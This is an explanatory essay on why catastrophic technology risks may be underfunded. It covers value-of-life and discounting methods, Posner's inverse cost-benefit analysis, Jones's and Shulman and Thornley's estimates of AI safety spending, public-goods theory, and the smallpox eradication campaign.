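# Why catastrophic technology risks are underfunded: the economic explanations and AI safety spending

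## What it means for a risk to be underfunded

Economists who study rare disasters often conclude that societies spend too little on preventing them. Their examples include natural hazards, such as asteroids and tsunamis, and human-made ones, such as engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have proposed reasons for this apparent shortfall, including the economics of shared benefits and the length of election cycles. These reasons don't establish that a shortfall exists, and governments and companies have spent very large sums on some feared hazards, including terrorism and nuclear accidents.

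A catastrophic technology risk is a small or uncertain chance that a technology causes losses on the scale of a nation, a civilisation or the human species. One example is a modified virus escaping from a laboratory and killing much of humanity. Writers define the category differently. The American judge Richard Posner's 2004 book, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, shaped much of the later discussion. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, pointed out that Posner's cases ranged from a 20 percent fall in world output to the destruction of the Earth. *The Japanese Catastrophe* (Posner, 2011) required only a very large loss with a probability that is very low, or unknown but believed to be low.

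### Basic terms

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), Posner imagined a tsunami that strikes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, which gives an expected loss of 2,500 deaths a year. Small yearly probabilities add up over time. US Army engineers had estimated the chance of a flood like the one in New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33 percent a year, which Posner noted in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008) comes to almost 10 percent over thirty years. Most hazards have many possible outcomes, so their expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its loss. For climate change and bioterrorism, Parson suspects that moderate catastrophes may contribute more to this sum than the very worst ones.

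To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Much of the literature uses that figure. The current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year.

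Discounting means counting a future cost or benefit as less than an equal one today, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from the White House office that reviews regulations (OIRA), gives an example at 7 percent, in which a $200 million cost counts as $187 million if it falls a year later and $163 million if it falls three years later. US agencies must use both 3 and 7 percent in their cost-benefit analyses. Over decades, the choice of rate can decide the result. A $1 billion loss fifty years away counts as $228 million at 3 percent and $34 million at 7 percent. A 2023 revision of the rules lowered the rate to 2 percent, but the government withdrew it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Many economists are uneasy about discounting lives like money. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian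 minister, observed in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that a 5 percent rate would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people now alive.

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids would protect even countries that contributed nothing to it. The economist Paul Samuelson set out the second condition, "no subtraction", in 1954, though the idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

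An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. A laboratory that spends less on containment keeps the savings, while its neighbours bear part of the danger.

### The test of the next dollar

A risk is underfunded when one more dollar of prevention would avoid more than a dollar of expected loss. Let P(x) be the yearly probability of the disaster when society spends x dollars a year on prevention, and let L be the loss. An extra dollar changes the probability by P′(x), which is negative if the money helps. The risk is therefore underfunded when −P′(x) × L is greater than 1. If returns diminish as spending grows, the best level of spending is where this product has fallen to 1.

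A huge L is therefore not enough to show that a risk is underfunded. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, so the expected loss before any prevention is $10 billion a year. The table gives four situations consistent with those stakes, using the next $1 billion of spending in place of the next dollar.

| Situation | Yearly spending now | Effect of another $1 billion a year | Expected loss avoided | Underfunded? |
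|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known measure works | $0 | The chance stays at 1 in 1,000 | $0 | No |
| A cheap fix has cut the chance to 1 in 10 million | $50 million | At best, the chance falls to zero | At most $1 million | No |
| A useful programme exists on paper | $0 | The chance falls from 10 to 8 in 10,000 | $2 billion | Yes |
| That programme is running, and the next idea is weaker | $1 billion | The chance falls from 8 to 7.5 in 10,000 | $500 million | No |

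With the cheap fix, almost nothing remains to buy, though spending $50 million against stakes of $10 trillion would alarm an observer who knew only those two figures. Where the programme is already running, society still faces an expected loss of $8 billion a year, but adding the weaker idea would waste money. Tsunami protection is somewhat similar. Posner judged that warning systems and public education would probably cost less than the losses they avoid, whereas moving people away from the coast would save more lives but in most places cost more than it was worth. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) likewise takes an efficient level of risk as the goal, since eliminating a catastrophic risk is often not worth attempting.

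Parson worked out how far comparing spending with expected loss can mislead. If each 1 percent rise in spending lowers the probability of disaster by *a* percent, whatever the starting point, the best level of spending is *a* times the expected loss that remains. Society should spend as much as that loss if *a* is 1, but only a tenth as much if *a* is 0.1. In the second case, a budget far below the expected loss would not be a sign of neglect.

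The results for AI also depend on how well the spending works. At a value of $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies that sum by a measure of the spending's effectiveness. Jones ran a model millions of times, drawing the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending from wide ranges. The best level of spending was 1 percent of GDP or more in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. The zeros came mostly from runs that combined a low risk with ineffective prevention. The ranges for effectiveness were assumptions, since nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe.

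Some measures, such as a telescope for detecting asteroids, work only when complete, so the test should compare the cost of the whole project with the whole loss it avoids. The test should also count the knowledge and liberty that people give up for prevention, which are hard to value in money. Parson notes that protection against bioterrorism consists largely of security measures and limits on research, and that the only evident way to limit the risk of a particle-accelerator accident is to restrict the science. A society also can't simply judge each hazard separately and add up the answers. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that it may do best to leave some catastrophes unaverted even when each project would be worthwhile on its own, because large projects compete for the same income.

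### Three meanings of "too little"

People who say that the world spends too little on a risk may mean that spending is small compared with the stakes, small compared with spending on the technology itself, or below the level that cost-benefit analysis supports. Only the third is underfunding as defined above, and the first two can also be true of a risk that is not underfunded.

Spending on a risk is often compared with a larger budget because the figures are easy to find. A year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Posner complained in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks* that NASA spent only $4 million of a budget of more than $10 billion on mapping dangerous asteroids. That ratio is evidence of NASA's priorities, but it does not establish what a second $4 million would have found. Posner's stronger point was that mapping might take another decade at the current pace, and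 that a finished map could give years of warning. The ratio of safety spending to development spending can still be a warning sign. Leigh argues that danger rises when the capacity to do harm grows much faster than the capacity to defend against it. But the right ratio depends on how hard the defence is, so the argument does not imply a particular one.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner conflate these meanings of "underfunded". They cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They then calculate that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk were at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. From the gap between these figures, they conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But the first figure is a share of AI research, and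 it counts papers rather than spending. The second is what complete safety would be worth if money could buy it. Their conclusion may be right, but only if more safety research would lower the risk by enough to justify its cost.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that many specific measures open to governments pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Jones also claims underfunding in the strict sense, writing that the world is very likely investing too little in reducing AI risk, although his conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions about effectiveness.

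### The explanations and where they came from

Five explanations recur in the literature:

- Prevention is a public good, so each country or company has a reason to leave the others to pay, which economists call free-riding.
- The developers of a dangerous technology collect its profits, while strangers and future generations bear much of the risk.
- People's willingness to pay for safety hardly rises with the number of lives at stake, a pattern known as scope insensitivity.
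- Politicians expect reward or blame only within a short political horizon, usually until the next election, and a rare disaster will probably come later.
- Insurers cannot cover the worst cases, and a company too small to pay for the harm it might cause (a "judgment-proof" company, in legal terms) has little reason to fear the part it could not pay.

Several of these predate the interest in human extinction. Disaster researchers had long studied floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents, and Zeckhauser, in *Economics of Catastrophes* (1996), considered liability, insurance and regulation as means of prevention. Posner's 2004 book applied this kind of analysis to four much larger hazards: asteroid impacts, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of further scientific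 advance. Parson was persuaded that more should be done about all four hazards, but he thought the method the book applied to them was too rough to be of much use.

Posner used the tsunami in December of the same year to explain why such risks are neglected. He cited short terms of office and free-riding among countries. He also argued that officials have limited attention and ignore whatever falls below some threshold, and that people have trouble with low probabilities. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk, expanded on the last reason in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that films had made the disasters easy to picture, but people could not grasp their probabilities. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman added a mathematical argument that the worst outcomes can dominate the average when uncertainty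 is fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. In a May 2026 lecture, Leigh applied similar explanations to AI and engineered pandemics, with more weight on future generations, who cannot vote or buy insurance today.

### Explaining low spending and proving it too low

Explaining why spending is low does not prove that it is too low. Posner's discussion of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked nuclear reactors on Japan's coast illustrates the difficulty. Japan had not strengthened the reactors' containment vessels enough or created a rapid-response force. Politicians' short horizons could explain this, but so could a sound comparison of costs and benefits. If such an earthquake would cost $100 billion and had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, precautions costing $1 billion a year or more would not be worthwhile. Posner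 suspected that Japan had passed up worthwhile measures, but he had seen no cost figures for the rapid-response force.

Some of the mechanisms can also push spending too high. Parson notes that people tend to ignore very small probabilities but overestimate them when a hazard is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded.

Cost-benefit estimates are the only direct evidence of underfunding, and they are only as reliable as their figures for the probability of disaster and the effect of an additional safety measure. Theoretical models can show that people who each act sensibly will together spend too little, but this depends on assumptions about what people want and know, which the models do not test. Experiments and surveys can isolate how people respond to a larger number of deaths, though usually through hypothetical choices that differ greatly from real budget decisions. Election results and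 budgets record what voters rewarded and what governments paid for, but many other influences also affect them. Insurance markets supply prices and show where private cover stops, but the price of cover is a poor guide to what a government should spend, and the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Apocalypse Next* warns that markets do not price such risks correctly. Comparing hazards tests the explanations for underfunding. If free-riding and short political horizons always kept spending down, nuclear safety and counter-terrorism would not have attracted so much money.

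## Cost-benefit estimates of what prevention is worth

A cost-benefit estimate for a catastrophic risk requires a probability, a number of deaths, a value per life, and some idea of how much a given amount of spending would lower the probability. Researchers have figures of varying quality for the first three but have mostly had to guess the fourth. Posner's method was a way to avoid needing the fourth.

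### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

Posner used a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided yearly spending on a risk by the loss the disaster would cause, which gave him the yearly probability that the spending implies. An ordinary analysis starts from a probability and works out how much to spend. Posner concluded that if the best estimate of the true probability is much higher than the implied one, society should spend more.

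For asteroids, Posner used NASA's annual spending at the time, $4 million, which has since grown. He supposed that an asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life. Dividing the spending by the loss gives implied odds of 1 in 750 million a year, which Parson rounds to 1 in 800 million. The estimated odds of such a strike were about 1 in 250,000 a year, some 3,000 times higher.

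Posner applied the method to all four of his hazards. The table gives his inputs as Parson reports them, with the best available estimates of the true probabilities.

| Hazard | Assumed loss | Yearly spending | Yearly odds the spending implies | Estimated yearly odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-kilometre asteroid | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | $600 trillion | $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
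| Particle-collider accident | $600 trillion | $1 million at most | 1 in 600 million | Upper bounds from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion |
| Abrupt climate change (US losses) | $67 trillion | About $2 billion | 1 in 39,000 | Around 1 in 10,000 |
| Bioterrorism (US losses) | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |

Posner's climate result no longer held after Parson's corrections. Posner had counted US spending on climate science but left out about $3 billion a year for technology. When Parson added that money and placed the catastrophe a few decades in the future, the odds implied by spending rose to about 1 in 10,000. That was close to the estimated odds, so spending might already have been about right.

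The entry for the ten-kilometre asteroid is also odd. The asteroid would kill everyone, yet its assumed loss is a fifth of the loss from the smaller asteroid, because Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold, to $50,000, for any risk below one in a million. Parson called this Posner's "strangest proposal". People already pay less to avoid a smaller risk. At $5 million per life, a person would pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death and 5 cents to avoid a one-in-100-million chance. Posner's cut would reduce the 5 cents to a twentieth of a cent.

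Posner gave three reasons for using a lower value of life for very small risks, and Parson rejected each of them. The first was that studies of risky choices do not cover risks this small. Parson replied that they could hardly do so, because the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, and that the missing data is not evidence for a lower value. The second was that people ignore some tiny risks, but they exaggerate others. The third was that willingness to pay behaves differently when the risk of death is large, but the standard models settle on a constant value of life once the risk is below roughly 1 in 1,000. Posner used the reduced value only to get lower bounds and still favoured more protection, so dropping it would strengthen his case.

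### Totals and margins

Parson's main objection is that the method compares total spending with the total loss, whereas the right amount to spend depends on what the next dollar achieves. A rule in American negligence law is ambiguous on the same point. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed holding people liable when they failed to take a precaution that cost less than the expected loss, but he did not make clear whether he meant the whole precaution or each additional amount of it. Posner himself had pointed out in 1972 that the rule leads to the best level of care when it applies to each additional amount.

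Parson's formula for the best budget, *a* times the expected loss that remains, shows the difference. To derive it, let E be yearly spending, L the loss, and P the probability of disaster, and suppose that

P = kE^(−a)

where k is a constant and *a* is again the percentage fall in probability for each 1 percent rise in spending, which economists call an elasticity. At the best budget, another dollar saves exactly a dollar of expected loss:

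akE^(−a−1) × L = 1

Multiplying both sides by *E* gives *E* = *aPL*, so the best ratio of spending to loss, *E/L*, is *aP*. Posner's method treats this ratio as *P*, which is right only if *a* equals 1 at every level of spending. He also gave each hazard a single probability, without considering how much existing precautions had already lowered it.

How much this matters depends on how far spending falls short of the expected loss. On Posner's figures, the expected loss from two-kilometre asteroids was $12 billion a year, about three thousand times the $4 million budget. Under Parson's formula, that budget would have been enough only if the elasticity *a* were about 0.0003, which means that doubling it would have cut the danger by about 0.02 percent. It's hard to believe that the first serious search for asteroids would achieve so little, provided that someone could then deflect what the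 telescopes found. Parson noted that nobody was developing a way to deflect asteroids, but he agreed that the case for doing more about them was clear. For climate change, spending might be as much as a tenth of the expected loss, and it would then be enough if *a* were 0.1.

Parson was fairly tolerant of the method as a rough guide, since Posner used it only to compare numbers that were far apart. Even then, it indicates only that society should do more, not how much more or which measures to take.

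### The collider

In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory started up a new machine for colliding heavy atomic nuclei. Some people feared that the collisions could create a "strangelet", a particle of an unfamiliar kind of matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. In the worst case, the reaction would continue until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Two teams estimated an upper limit on the probability, partly from the Moon's survival of billions of years of cosmic-ray strikes. A team at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year. Brookhaven's own team put it at 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under other assumptions.

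Inverse cost-benefit analysis is of little use here because there is so little spending to base it on. Posner wrote that nobody was spending anything to reduce the risk, which implies a probability of zero, but any real probability is higher than that. If the safety studies count as spending of $1 million a year, the implied probability is 1 in 600 million, which is within the range of the ceilings.

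The actual decision was whether to run the collider, so Posner also compared its benefits with its costs. He put the benefits at $250 million a year for ten years and the cost at $1.7 billion, for a net gain of $400 million after discounting. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, which added a cost of $500 million and turned the gain into a loss of $100 million. With CERN's upper limit on the probability, the cost of the risk falls to $10 million and the collider is again worth running. A conventional value of life would multiply the cost of the risk by 40 to 100, which could turn the gain back into a loss. Posner also thought the research might be worth nothing, in which case the collider was a waste of money regardless of the risk.

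Parson doubted that calculation would settle whether to give up the experiments, because people who disagree about that also disagree about the value of knowledge.

### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones built a model that supplies the missing input, the effect of spending, as an explicit assumption. He began with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up almost 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk, and many AI experts think the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least that high. Jones gave the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier model that used an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent, Hall, Jones and Klenow found that Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

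The value of a statistical life leads to similarly large numbers. The $100,000 that a person would pay to remove a 1 percent risk of death is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but it is a single payment that protects perhaps forty remaining years of life. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, the payment to remove the whole risk comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

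In the model, a typical person with income y chooses how much to consume, c, and how much to spend on safety, x. A catastrophe may come once, at the end of the first period, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings, V is the value of the life that follows if there is no catastrophe, and β discounts it to the present. The best x is the one at which a little more consumption and a little more safety are worth the same. Jones rearranges that condition into

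s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. This is Parson's corrected formula in other symbols, with η in place of *a*, so his objection to Posner does not apply to Jones. An American life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side comes to 1.8 percent.

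For the full results, Jones needed to specify how the risk falls as spending grows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could remove at most. N is the number of people, and α governs how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α through a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. His baseline assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that half of it is removable, that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and that the danger arrives in ten years. It gives no weight to future generations.

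| Jones's assumptions | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in twenty years | 10.2% |
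| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective safety measures can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, the best budget is lower than in the baseline because less of the risk remains to be removed.

In Jones's millions of randomized simulations, optimal spending on prevention averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. The average rose to 18.4 percent when one future generation counted, and to 20.7 percent when the risk could be as high as 10 percent. These figures have hardly changed since. Jones kept the headline claim of at least 1 percent of GDP in the published chapter. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, put that 1 percent at more than $310 billion a year and gave the average as slightly more than 8 percent.

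For the third of runs that gave zero, Jones offers a rule of thumb: the best spending is zero if

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years before the danger arrives and W is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, W is about 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It drops below 1 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, if spending is five times less effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

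### A problem with the ten years

The T in this rule is hard to justify. A ten-year programme has ten times the effect of a one-year programme but also costs ten times as much, so the number of years should cancel out. It remains in the working paper's rule because Jones counts ten years of effect but only one year of lost consumption.

In the baseline result, spending 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years costs a person about 1.6 years' income and removes two-thirds of the removable risk. Jones estimates that removing all of that risk is worth only 0.6 years' income, so the 1.6 years' income buys a benefit worth about 0.4.

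If the model included the cost of all ten years of spending, the best level of spending would be zero in the baseline and in more than a third of the random runs. The simpler calculation that gave 1.8 percent has the same flaw, and its result spread over a decade is about 0.2 percent a year. The later statements repeat the 8 percent average, so they presumably have this problem too.

The corrected baseline gives zero because Jones assumed that the first dollars do little, with 1 percent of a year's GDP lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 29,000. Some spending would be worthwhile if the first dollars were about two and a half times as effective. It would also be worthwhile at the baseline effectiveness if one future generation counted, since that triples the value of survival. The 0.2 percent figure comes from a different formula, in which the first dollars are extremely productive.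 Nobody has evidence on which formula is closer to the truth, so the zero does not show that AI safety deserves no money.

### The case without future generations

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, relies on the ordinary cost-benefit rules of US agencies. Many other arguments for preventing extinction rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this is the wrong argument to put to a democratic government, because many voters don't accept it and, taken seriously, it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule cuts in risk.

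They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates for the next hundred years come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

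Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
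- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted for ten years at 7 percent, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

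All of these inputs are standard or cautious except the assumed effect of the package. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it amounts to removing only about a twentieth of the risk they assume, but they offer no measurement of what any part of the package achieves.

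The total also combines very different parts. Of the roughly $320 billion in their costing, about $300 billion goes to protection against pandemics and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. AI accounts for more than half of the risk they assume but about 3 percent of the money. A package can pass the test as a whole even if some of its parts fail, so the $646 billion is weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

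The case for the pandemic measures has firmer support because the probability of a pandemic can be estimated from history, while AI has no comparable record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. The reader needs to accept only that the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics.

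### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, an analyst calculates how large an unknown input would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs, then judges whether that value is plausible. RAND, an American research organisation, has taken this approach to AI. In an October 2025 report, listed on its *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page, RAND considered what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. In March 2026 it published *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, which, according to the discussion site Society Speaks, uses break-even analysis to examine whether such an investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about the risks, benefits and costs of AI.

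On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 1 in 1,600. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, a reduction of 1 in 4,000 is enough. On the cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI, taken alone, would need to lower the chance by only about 1 in 65,000.

Jones differs from Shulman and Thornley on how much spending reduces the risk, although neither paper presents this as a disagreement. In Jones's baseline, $10 billion lowers the risk by less than 1 in 500,000, which is too little to pay for itself. Shulman and Thornley expect well over ten times as much risk reduction per dollar, averaged over their whole package. Both papers use similar values of life and treat the risk as substantial, so the gap comes from their assumptions about how effective the spending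 is, which neither paper measured.

### What sceptics attack

The probabilities are easy to dispute because no event has ever killed 5 billion people, so they can't be estimated from past frequency. Ord's figures are one person's judgments. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley admit that in an earlier survey of such researchers, small changes in wording changed the answers by an implausible amount. They reply that their conclusion needs only a risk above some low value. That is a reasonable reply for their cautious calculation, but a smaller risk also leaves less for any programme to remove. If the true risk this decade were 0.05 percent, no programme could cut it by 0.1 percentage points. Fat-tailed uncertainty is another difficulty, but it can raise the estimated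 value of prevention.

Parson's complaint about the collider applies more widely. When an analyst can defend a wide range of values for each input, the result may mainly reflect the analyst's choices. Parson suspected that people would often construct the numbers to justify a decision they had already made on other grounds. Estimates based on budgets also leave out the benefits lost to restrictions. A rule that delayed a dangerous AI system might need few staff to enforce and still deprive the public of large benefits.

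Others accept the benefits but object that the money could do more good elsewhere. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one contributor notes that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million that Jones uses. For a donor who values all lives equally, this is a strong objection to paying $10 million per life for AI safety, though not to cheaper measures. It has less force against a government deciding how to protect its own citizens. US agencies already approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each American life they save, and the same objection applies equally to those rules.

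## Public goods and costs borne by others

A global estimate adds up the benefits of prevention as though a single payer received them all. Each government counts mainly its own share, so nobody may be willing to pay for a measure even when it is worth far more than it costs.

### Samuelson's condition

For an ordinary good such as bread, the right amount is the one at which another loaf is worth what it costs to the person who eats it. Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so their benefits add up. Samuelson's condition is that society should supply a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

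MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person or country, and so on up to the last, and MC is what that unit costs. The test of the next dollar is the same condition applied to prevention. L is the sum of all the countries' losses, so −P′(x) × L is the sum of their benefits from another dollar, and the cost, MC, is 1.

Suppose ten equal countries face a shared danger, and each dollar of prevention avoids $5 of expected loss, spread evenly among them. A country that spends a dollar gets back only 50 cents, so none of them pays. If all ten agreed to put 10 cents towards each dollar, each would avoid 50 cents of expected loss for its 10 cents. The agreement would be fragile, though, because a country that withheld its 10 cents would raise the world's expected loss by 50 cents and bear only 5 cents of that itself.

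Now suppose one of the ten would suffer 40 percent of the loss. Each dollar it spends saves it $2, so it will spend even without an agreement with the others. If returns diminish, however, it will stop while further spending would still save the group more than it costs.

| Spending | Loss avoided worldwide | Loss avoided in the large country | Does it pay alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
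| Second $1 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | Yes |
| Third $1 billion | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Fourth $1 billion | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| Fifth $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | No |

The large country spends $3 billion, although spending another billion would save $2 billion worldwide. The other nine countries spend nothing. If one of them paid for the first billion, the large country would spend only $2 billion, and the total would still be $3 billion.

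### Three kinds of global public good

The harm from free-riding depends on how countries' efforts combine. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguished global public goods that depend on the total effort of all states, those that depend on the state that contributes least (the weakest link), and those that depend on a single best effort by one state or a few.

| Type | Examples of prevention | What self-interest predicts about funding |
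|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases or ozone-destroying chemicals | Most countries pay too little, and those with the most to lose pay most |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease; containing dangerous pathogens in every laboratory that holds them | Each country does its part if it expects the others to, and rich countries pay for those that cannot |
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid; inventing a vaccine | One large country may pay for everything while the rest pay nothing |

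Single best efforts are public goods that one willing country can supply alone, so they seem the easiest to fund. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book *Why Cooperate?*, warned that they still tend to be undersupplied because leaders would rather leave the cost to another country that could afford it.

AI safety involves more than one type of public good. Developing a safety technique that anyone can copy is a single-best-effort problem. Getting every developer to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem if one careless developer could cause a disaster. A large country might therefore pay for the research alone and still not get the protection it wanted.

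Weakest-link goods can also be harder to supply than the table suggests. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* models the decision to eradicate an infectious disease. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population without immunity, a country must immunise a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of its people to eliminate the disease at home. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the fraction is about five-sixths. The disease disappears from the world only if every country reaches that level. As other countries succeed, fewer infections cross the border into the last one, so it has less to gain from eliminating the disease. Yet its decision now matters most to the other countries, which must keep vaccinating until it eliminates the disease.

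The best way to get every country to eliminate a disease depends on what the last country would gain from doing so. If elimination is worthwhile for each country once all the others have done it, countries need only assurance that everyone will take part. If it is not worthwhile for the last country, the others must pay or penalise it. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, describes these two situations as the most likely.

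### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The campaign that ended it ran from 1967 to 1979 and cost $23 million a year. The Center for Global Development reports that countries where the disease was still spreading paid $200 million in total and international donors paid $98 million. The United States recoups its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

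In theory, free-riding should not have threatened the campaign to eradicate smallpox. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) reasoned that countries had enough to gain from eliminating the disease at home, and that rich countries had enough to gain from helping those that could not. He estimated the global benefits at more than 400 times the cost, though his earlier paper had given a ratio of about 90. Yet the campaign almost failed for lack of money. Members of the World Health Organization approved its first budget by a margin of two votes, Barrett noted, and in the first seven years donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

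Global Policy summarises Barrett's two explanations for this. Each rich country expected another to pay, and no strong lobby pressed any government to give. The American savings suggest that the lack of a lobby mattered a great deal, since a contribution fourteen times as large would still have paid for itself within a year of eradication. But the record does not show how much each cause contributed.

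Smallpox is also the exception among eradication campaigns. In 1969, governments gave up on eradicating malaria, largely because of insufficient money and failed national programmes, according to *Polio health economics*. In 1988 they resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, but missed that date.

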